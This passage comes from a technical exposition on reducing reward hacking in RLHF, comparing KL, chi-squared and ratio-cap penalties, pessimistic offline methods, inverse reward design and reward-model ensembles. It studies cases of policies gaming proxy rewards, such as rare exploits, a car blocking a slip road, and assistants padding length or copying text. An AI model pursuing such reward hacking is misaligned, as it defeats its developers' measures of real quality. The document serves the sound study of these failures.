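The bound therefore requires only that the errors have finite variance, and σ is their ordinary standard deviation. In the example of the one-in-a-thousand trick that scores 5, σ is 0.16. A policy that always uses the trick has a χ² of 999, so the bound is 5, which equals the reward model's error on that policy's outputs.

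Capping the ratio of π to π0 requires a weaker assumption still, that the average size of the error is finite under π0. If π(y) ≤ C · π0(y) for every response y, no kind of response becomes more than C times as common as it was, so the average size of the error grows by at most a factor of C.

The best-known design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists it among the alternatives for avoiding reward hacking. A quantilizer ranks the responses of π0 by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each response in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under π0, and the rest get probability zero. No other policy that makes responses at most 1/q times as likely has a higher average proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling also has a cap, because it makes a response at most n times as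 likely.

A quantilizer is equivalent to selecting responses above a score threshold. Kwa and colleagues showed that this can be useless when errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold rises without limit. A designer who instead fixes q at 1% knows in advance that the policy will do at most 100 times as much harm as π0 on average, though it may still do no good.

A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, a χ² of 99 and a largest ratio of 100. The table shows how often a policy could use an exploit under a cap set at each of these values.

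| Cap | Exploit with probability 1 in 1,000 under π0 | Exploit with probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 4.6 nats | 75% | 38% |
| χ² of 99 | 32% | 1% |
| Ratio of 100 | 10% | 0.01% |

The measures differ most on the rarest exploits, which also matters for Cohen and colleagues' objection. The one-in-a-billion switch to reward-maximising behaviour has a KL of about 21 nats and a χ² of about a billion. The stricter measures help less with the button that the imitator presses 1% of the time. A policy that always presses it has a χ² of 99 and a ratio of 100, so all three caps in the table would allow it.

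### The price of an extreme error

In the example with the tail 1/t³, raising the probability of errors above t from 1/t³ to 10/t added about 15 points to the average error, while the KL divergence shrank toward zero as t grew. The chi-squared divergence of the same change is roughly the new probability squared, divided by the old probability, which is 100t. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows as the errors become more extreme, with the divergence rising from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to 10 million at t = 100,000.

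The policy that gains 15 points with the smallest χ² divergence from π0 favours responses with errors above 5.5, in proportion to how far the errors exceed 5.5. Its divergence is about 665. About six in a thousand responses from π0 have errors this large, so developers would have a fair chance of noticing them.

A penalty of λχ² also gives the objective a maximum, which no KL penalty could do here. Error adds at most σ√χ² to the proxy reward and the penalty subtracts λχ², so the difference is at most σ²/(4λ).

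Chi-squared gives this protection only when the error has finite variance. With the tail 1/t^1.5, the same construction raises the average error by about 30 points while its chi-squared falls from 3.1 at a threshold of 1,000 to 0.32 at 100,000, so chi-squared fails in the same way as KL. A cap on the ratio still works because the mean is finite. A cap of 100 limits the average error to about 65 points.

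### Pessimism with a fixed set of labels

Chi-squared still works under heavy tails. A second argument for it comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions for itself. Researchers there handle gaps in the data through pessimism. They give each policy the lowest value that is plausible given the data, then choose the policy with the highest such value.

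*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* applies this idea to RLHF with a fixed set of n comparisons between responses from π0. It measures how well the data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient, the average ratio E_π[π/π0], which equals 1 + χ². The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. It is 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response with probability 1/1,000 under π0, so only a thousandth of the data is relevant to that policy.

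Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on π0's responses is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). Developers can estimate ε, and it shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas the adversary assumed in the argument for the KL penalty had no connection to the data. In this theory, the penalty coefficient falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so the penalty loosens as the reward model improves.

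Under the resulting guarantee, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. Training therefore never does much worse than π0, and it nearly matches any better policy that the data cover well. Methods without pessimism need data that cover every policy training might choose. The paper cites earlier proofs that ordinary KL-penalised training also has this requirement, at least for simple models.

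An example in the paper has four possible responses. A safe response has probability 1/2 under π0 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. The fourth response also has a true reward of 0. About 14% of the time, no comparison includes either rare response, and the reward model may then assign the high reward to the wrong one.

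With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01, a KL-penalised policy would give the wrong rare response almost every time. Under the paper's penalty, which combines chi-squared with KL, it would do so about 0.2% of the time and otherwise give the safe response. Raising β to 0.11 would also fix the KL-penalised policy in this example, which would then give the safe response 98% of the time. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that sometimes no value of β works for the KL penalty.

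### A one-line change to DPO

The paper turns the theory into a training method by modifying direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023 that does without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the exponential tilt. If π is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, then the reward must be

U(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between any two of their scores. If w is the ratio π/π0, the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ is then σ(β log w(y) − β log w(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. DPO trains the language model directly to maximize the probability of the labellers' recorded choices. It is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, so it has the same weakness.

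The new method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w and clips extreme differences. The formula for the reward at the optimum contains w + log w when the penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half of χ². The KL term is included because, under χ² alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula then no longer holds. Any positive weight on KL prevents this, and the guarantee does not depend on the size of the weight.

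For high scores, the ratio now grows about linearly with the score instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal ratio is at most roughly 1 + R/β, whereas under KL it could reach exp(R/β). At β = 0.5, the one-in-a-thousand trick makes up 0.9% of responses under the combined penalty, compared with 96% under KL. Lowering β to 0.02 raises its share under the combined penalty to only about 24%.

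*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* tests χPO with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with a baseline's. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
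| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the usual setting for DPO, with β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the margin of error. DPO's performance collapses when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long, while χPO's mostly does not. Part of this difference arises because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies did stay closer to π0 in KL. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but much weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

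The guarantee assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. According to the paper, such a factor is unavoidable under that model. The bound therefore shows how the shortfall shrinks with more data, but is of little use for estimating its size on a real dataset. When no single score can represent people's preferences, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the paper proves that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee.

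### Proxies that correlate with the truth

In the coverage argument, the reward model is wrong because it has too little data. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to be wrong for any reason, including a designer's poor choice of what to measure. They assume only that proxy reward and true reward have a positive correlation r on the behaviour of π0. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the situations the designers have in mind. Under this assumption, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than π0.

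Their main theorem measures each reward's gain over π0 in that reward's own standard deviations under π0:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, where r is their correlation. The remainder has variance 1 − r². Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the policy's expected remainder by √((1 − r²) χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

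Unlike Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorems, this one does not require light tails or independence between error and quality, though both variances must be finite. A policy whose proxy gain exceeds the penalty is certain to be better than π0. This condition is hard to meet with a weak proxy. The largest possible proxy gain at a given χ² is √χ², and a policy must achieve at least 87% of that maximum when r = 0.5, but only 44% when r = 0.9. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy can meet the condition, so the theorem supports only staying at π0.

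A short calculation shows why a positive correlation can be enough. The policy that maximises E_π[U] − λχ² has the ratio

π(y)/π0(y) = 1 + (U(y) − average U)/(2λ),

provided that λ is large enough to keep every ratio from going below zero. Its true reward exceeds π0's by Cov(U, V)/(2λ), which is positive whenever the correlation is. The similar formula for the KL penalty held only for jointly normal rewards, whereas this one holds for any shape of distribution with finite variance. The catch is that λ has to be large. If the lowest score lies four standard deviations below the average, the formula covers gains in true reward of at most r/4 standard deviations. A weaker penalty cuts off the lowest-scoring responses altogether, and then the correlation alone no longer guarantees an improvement.

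### Actions or the states they lead to

The theorem applies to agents that act over many steps. For these agents, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the occupancy measures of π and π0, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the states that π reaches.

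A small change in action probabilities can lead to a large change in the states a policy reaches. In a simulation of diabetes care where the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin than π0 at every step. This hardly changes its action probabilities, but it gradually pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective and lowers true reward.

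For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two comparisons give the same result. Their results differ when a model uses tools or talks with a person over several turns, because the environment's replies affect which states the model reaches.

Nobody can compute occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from π0's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. They tested the method in five environments, training each policy with five random seeds. The table shows the median true reward for each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher is better in every row.

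| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

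In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, a self-driving car learned to stop on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway never had to let anyone in.

Outside RLHF, much of the improvement comes from comparing occupancy rather than from using chi-squared. In the glucose simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9 thousand, almost as good as chi-squared. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task, a small grid world, where it scored 9.17 against 6.86 for KL.

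In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score as the true reward. That score reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.27 and 0.07. The gap of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs. Using a KL penalty instead of none raised the score by 7.65 points, almost sixty times the gain from replacing KL with chi-squared.

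There is stronger evidence that chi-squared is more reliable. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with π0, the chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five had hacked the reward. One bad run in five matters to a developer who trains once, but five runs are a small sample for estimating how often this happens.

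### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption and return to the idea of an adversary. Theirs may choose any true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under π0, and the policy maximises its reward under the worst choice. With u as the gain in proxy reward, again in standard deviations, the worst-case gain in true reward is

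r · u − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − u²).

The new term, χ² − u², is the part of the policy's movement away from π0 that adds no proxy reward. The adversary can make this part harmful without changing the correlation. If a policy gains as much proxy reward as its χ² allows, then u² = χ² and the penalty is zero. With r = 0.5 and a χ² of 1, such a policy is certain to gain 0.5 standard deviations of true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees only 0.27.

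Both formulas equal zero when u² = (1 − r²) χ², so for a given r they certify the same policies as no worse than π0. But they rank policies differently, so the choice of formula affects which policy training will favour.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in the same five environments. In RLHF, their method's worst case was 0.10 standard deviations below π0, against 1.84 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One would expect a better worst case from a method that trains for it. The results on true reward did not favour either method overall. Liu and colleagues' method scored slightly lower in RLHF (16.32 against 16.51, with π0 at 15.97) and lower in the traffic and tomato tasks, but higher in the pandemic and glucose simulations.

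Some of the worst cases are implausible as human goals. In the traffic simulation, the new method's worst case was 268 standard deviations below π0, and the older method's was about 19,600 below. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a set containing every correlated reward may be too broad. They also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features such as commuting time and acceleration. Using the narrower set raised true reward in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it requires designers to know the right features. When the true reward included features missing from training, the narrower method lost much of its worst-case advantage.

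### Unknown correlations and useful changes

All of these methods require a number that developers do not have, since the correlation r depends on the unmeasured true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several coefficients and reported the one with the best true reward, which is possible in simulation but not in practice. Liu and colleagues chose r by its worst-case result and write that there is no principled way to select it. They suggest that developers without prior knowledge start with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4.

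Developers could estimate r by asking careful judges to rate a sample of π0's responses, but the sample would usually miss rare errors. Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except on one response in a million, which it overrates by 1,000 points. The correlation is then 0.71. A sample of 10,000 responses would miss the error 99% of the time and give an estimated correlation of 1, for which the recommended penalty under the theory is zero. The chi-squared bound requires only a finite variance, but if the tail is heavy, most of that variance can come from responses nobody has seen.

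The stricter penalties also limit changes that developers want. A response may be rare because it is better than what π0 usually writes, such as a correct solution to a hard problem. If π0 finds that solution once in a million attempts, a ratio cap of 100 lets the trained policy produce it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A KL budget of 14 nats would let the policy produce it every time.

Many small changes can also produce a large chi-squared divergence. Suppose training slightly changes the style at each of 500 tokens, adding 0.01 nats of KL per token. If the tokens are independent, KL adds up to 5 nats, while chi-squared compounds to about 20,000. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the KL bound limits this policy's average error to 3.2 points, and the chi-squared bound allows 141. For light-tailed errors and long texts, KL can therefore more accurately indicate how much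 error a policy could have collected.

A penalty can prevent much of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward raised it from −12.26 to −2.65, while the best penalised policy reached only −10.24. But in the traffic simulation, the penalised policies came close to the best possible result.

A defender of pessimism can reply that with a fixed set of labels, nobody knows which rare responses are good. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* makes this argument for its own guarantee. It notes that collecting new labels during training also reduces overoptimization but is too expensive for many developers. Labels on the trained policy's own responses would show whether a newly common behaviour was a real improvement or exploited an error in the reward model.

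## Stating the uncertainty about the reward explicitly

Like the KL penalty, chi-squared penalties and ratio caps treat two responses alike if they are equally rare under the reference policy, regardless of how many comparisons support each score. Suppose both responses score 3, but the score backed by many comparisons is probably right to within 0.1, while the one backed by few could easily be off by 2. The optimal policy produces both responses equally often. Raising β would weaken the influence of both scores, although only one is that uncertain.

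In the Google study *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the KL penalty does not directly address errors in the reward model, and that developers want a policy to depart from π0 wherever they can be confident of an improvement. The alternative is to represent uncertainty about the reward explicitly, as a probability distribution over rewards or a group of candidate reward models, and to lower a response's score where the candidates disagree. That would cut the unfamiliar response's score and leave the familiar one's almost unchanged. The approach works only if the candidates disagree where the reward model is wrong.

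### The stated reward as evidence

An early version of this idea came from robotics, in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on her test maps. None of those maps contains lava, so her function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximizes the function as written may drive straight through the lava.

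Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose the function because it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells on a path. If the true weights are w, the probability that Alice writes the weights w̃ is proportional to exp(b · w·φ̃). Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the paths that w̃ produces on the training maps, and b measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

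P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(b · w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function that she could have written.

No path on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot stays exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start, though it learns a good deal about dirt and grass. A KL penalty has no counterpart to this step, because nothing in it records which situations the designer considered.

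The robot also has to account for its uncertainty about the reward when choosing a path. Maximising average reward would ignore that uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of reward weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the set.

Inverse Reward Design tested this in a grid world where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took its reward function literally. In another test, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

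In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. When Alice fitted her reward directly to those measurements, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. Every method did much worse when she fitted it to the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it learned from had been planned using the classifier's labels.

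None of these experiments uses a reference policy, so all the protection comes from explicit uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the robot avoids anything new, including "a giant pot of gold". They expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which is the subject of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). The posterior is also not much use unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants.

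### Caution needs a reference point

Worst-case planning has a technical problem that carries over to language models. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions possible:

| | Path A | Path B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Reward function 2 | 8 | 9 | B |
| Worst case | 3 | 2 | A |
| Reward function 2, minus 7 | 1 | 2 | B |
| New worst case | 1 | 2 | B |

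Subtracting 7 from every score under reward function 2 doesn't change which option scores highest under that function, but it reverses the cautious choice from A to B. To compare rewards across hypotheses, the robot has to measure them from a common baseline.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines. The one that worked best gave typical behaviour on the training maps a value of zero under every hypothesis, so a robot that was very unsure behaved as it would have in training. This default is much like a reference policy. An agent that represents its doubt explicitly still needs something safe to do when the doubt is large, and π0 is an obvious candidate.

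In RLHF the problem arises because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two reward models fitted to the same comparisons can differ by any constant on any prompt. If one of five models scored every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others did, the minimum would nearly always be that model's score, and the other four would rarely affect it. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls all the models' scores towards zero.

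### Three ways to combine several reward models

A reward ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning k scores, R₁ to R_k, into one:

- the mean of the scores
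- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

If four members score a response 0 and one scores it 10, the mean is 2, so a policy can still gain reward by fooling one member. The minimum is 0. With λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6, which is lower than any member's score. The minimum needs no coefficient but ignores every score except the lowest. The variance rule uses all the scores, but someone has to choose λ.

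### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a game against an adversary. In the game that Brekelmans and colleagues attached to the KL penalty, the adversary altered scores across responses, within limits set by π0. Here the adversary alters the agent's beliefs about a single response. Let p be the agent's probability distribution over the reward r that the response deserves. The adversary may replace p with any distribution Q but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so, and the response's effective reward is the lowest value of

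E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The identity used earlier to solve the penalised training problem also solves this one. With −r in place of the score, Q in place of π and p in place of π0, it becomes, after a change of sign,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*),

where Q* is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). The last term is never negative and vanishes when Q = Q*, so

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

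This is the optimistic formula from the Bayesian reading with two signs reversed, so uncertainty now lowers the score. The formula approaches the mean when β is large, because the adversary can hardly move away from p, and the minimum when β is near zero, because the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). At β = 1, the familiar response from the start of this section has an effective reward of 2.995 and the unfamiliar one drops to 1, so a policy that started out equally likely to give either would give the familiar one 88% of the time.

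Outside the normal case, the variance rule is an approximation, and it can be a bad one. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten in which eight members score a response high and two score it low. If the high scores are 2 and the low scores are −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
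| 2 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.02 | −1.97 | −62.8 |

At β = 0.25 the approximation is already far below −2, the lowest score any member gave, so no distribution over the members' scores could produce it. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when estimating the variance, which makes the approximation −4.49.) At β = 1 the approximation is too lenient, because it leaves out the skew the two objectors create.

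Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, arguing that little can be learned about the shape of a distribution from a few scores. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their argument is fair at large β, but at the values common in RLHF the exact formula seems safer, since it at least stays within the range of the scores.

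Setting λ to 1/(2β) also assumes that the adversary's coefficient equals the KL coefficient. With β = 0.01, λ would be 50. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and λ = 0.1 in one of their reinforcement-learning tests. The value 0.1 corresponds to an adversary's coefficient of 5. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated ensembles. A simpler explanation for the 500-fold gap between 0.1 and 50 is that distance from π0 and distrust of the reward need separate settings.

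### Which tail matters now

With the ordinary KL penalty, the danger comes from the upper tail of the reward error across π0's responses. The pessimistic formula makes the lower tail of each response's possible rewards important instead. The effective reward depends mainly on how bad the response might be, because exp(−r/β) is largest where r is lowest.

A low score from one ensemble member can therefore cancel very high scores from the others. Suppose every member scores ordinary responses at 0, and a fraction q of the members score some other response at 0 or less. Then E[exp(−r/β)] is at least q, so the effective reward is at most β log(1/q). After the exponential tilt, the response can become at most 1/q times as common relative to ordinary responses as it was under π0. If one member in five gives the low score, the limit is a factor of five, even if the other four score the response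 at a million. This works like the ratio caps of the previous section, but it applies only to responses on which the members disagree. Responses on which they agree can become as common as their scores imply.

In the running example, a one-in-a-thousand trick that scored 5 made up 96% of responses at β = 0.5. If one of five ensemble members correctly scores the trick 0, it still makes up 75% of responses under the mean score, but only 0.5% under the pessimistic score.

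The variance rule penalizes deviations above the mean as much as deviations below it. If nine members score a response 1 and the tenth scores it 100, the exact effective reward at β = 1 is 1.1, close to the score the nine gave. The variance rule with the matching λ of 0.5 gives −430, because the one high score makes the variance so large.

Heavy tails can still cause trouble when they are in the agent's beliefs about the reward. If the agent believes that the chance of a response's reward being below −x falls only as 1/x³, then E[exp(−r/β)] is infinite, the effective reward is minus infinity, and the policy will never give that response. If the agent believed this about every response, it could not rank them. For such cases, Hahami and colleagues suggest using quantiles, for example the average reward over the worst tenth of possibilities. An ensemble of five reward models hides the problem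 without solving it, because five scores cannot represent a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster.

### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setting where they could measure true reward. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They also made a noisy version of the dataset by flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, most often with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, but the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer differed. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

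With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats from π0), the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Final true reward was about 30% higher with ensembles than with single reward models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test because many runs went far beyond 8.4 nats. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 ended it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to end overoptimisation, and its performance was noticeably worse. The explicit uncertainty estimate thus let Coste and colleagues use a KL penalty 20 times smaller, though they still needed one to end overoptimisation.

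With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores for the policy's outputs grew about 2.5-fold over training when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. Maximising the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses the members disagreed about, as the theory of ensembles predicts. The small increase under the variance rule is weaker evidence, because training pushed the variance down directly and would have done so even if the errors had not fallen.

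Two features of the design favour ensembles. The labels came from a model that was right by definition, so the small reward models could be wrong because of noise, limited data or limited size, but not because the judges valued the wrong things. Labels were also flipped at random, whereas human mistakes are often biased in one direction.

Most other work also adds an uncertainty penalty to the KL penalty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the variance penalties of several earlier papers as a supplement to the KL penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on closeness to π0 alone. In its experiments on reasoning models, keeping a model closer to π0 during training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when the model later learned online.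 The reward came from an ensemble of three reward models, whose disagreement helped diagnose the failure.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models in an ensemble were too alike when all were built from one pretrained model. They therefore pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on every task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate news summaries.

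The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones agreed with the human labels on Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more on optimised text. When two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on Reddit summaries and assistant replies. When one model picked a response, other models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too.

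Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a mixed ensemble beat the reference model's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining the scores mattered much less. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, which suggests that most of the gain came from averaging out mistakes and little from pessimism.

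In their reinforcement learning experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues always used a KL penalty and varied its strength. Ensembles gave more reward for the same divergence from π0, so they call ensembles and the KL penalty complementary. Reward hacking still occurred, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. It also appeared worse when measured with the language model PaLM 2, an independent judge, than with a large reward model trained on the same human preferences, which had presumably learned some of the same mistakes.

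They then looked for habits that every member rewarded:

- Assistants trained with the ensemble wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled too.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became short and dropped their numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could be false.

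The copying resembles that of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers, whose labellers also rewarded it. In each case the ensemble members agreed, so penalising disagreement had no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can therefore move to a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

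### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error its disagreement reveals. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ², and any two of those errors have correlation ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

while their disagreement, the average squared distance of a judge's score from the mean score, is on average

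σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The table applies these formulas to five judges with σ = 1. The last column gives Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the expected amount by which the average score overstates quality when a developer picks the best of 1,000 responses and errors are normally distributed.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
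| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.6 |

As the judges share more of their errors, their average score becomes less reliable, but they also disagree less. Someone who treats disagreement as a warning would therefore worry least in the bottom row, where the average is least reliable. Adding judges does not help much. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would leave the average with a variance of 0.5, and five judges reduce the variance only as much as about 1.7 independent ones would.

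No analysis of an ensemble's scores can reveal an error that all its members share. If every member gives long answers two extra points, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were two points better. Developers therefore need some outside measure. A single outside judge is not enough unless they know how it errs. Random noise in that judge's scores looks just like an error shared by all the members. If the judge has the same biases as the members, comparing their scores with its own will not reveal their shared error, as apparently happened with Eisenstein and colleagues' large reward model. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

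Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for KL-penalised training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, training on their mean approaches the result of training on the true reward as more models are added. If the models share a bias, training approaches the optimum for the biased reward. The gap between these two outcomes can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. At β = 0.02, a shared bias of 0.1 points in favour of a response makes it e⁵ (about 148) times as common as it should be, relative to a response whose reward is estimated without bias.

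### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training and running five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty with a single one. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes reward models that predict a spread of rewards for each response from Bayesian ones, which keep a probability distribution over their own weights. The spread can reflect disagreement among people, which more data will not remove. If thousands of labellers split evenly between two responses, the reward model can still be confident that the two deserve equal scores. The distribution over weights represents what the data have not settled, and pessimism is meant to address this kind of uncertainty.

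Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, describe a common Bayesian design. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum θ·z. Training starts from a normal prior over θ, and a normal approximation to the posterior gives the uncertainty of a score:

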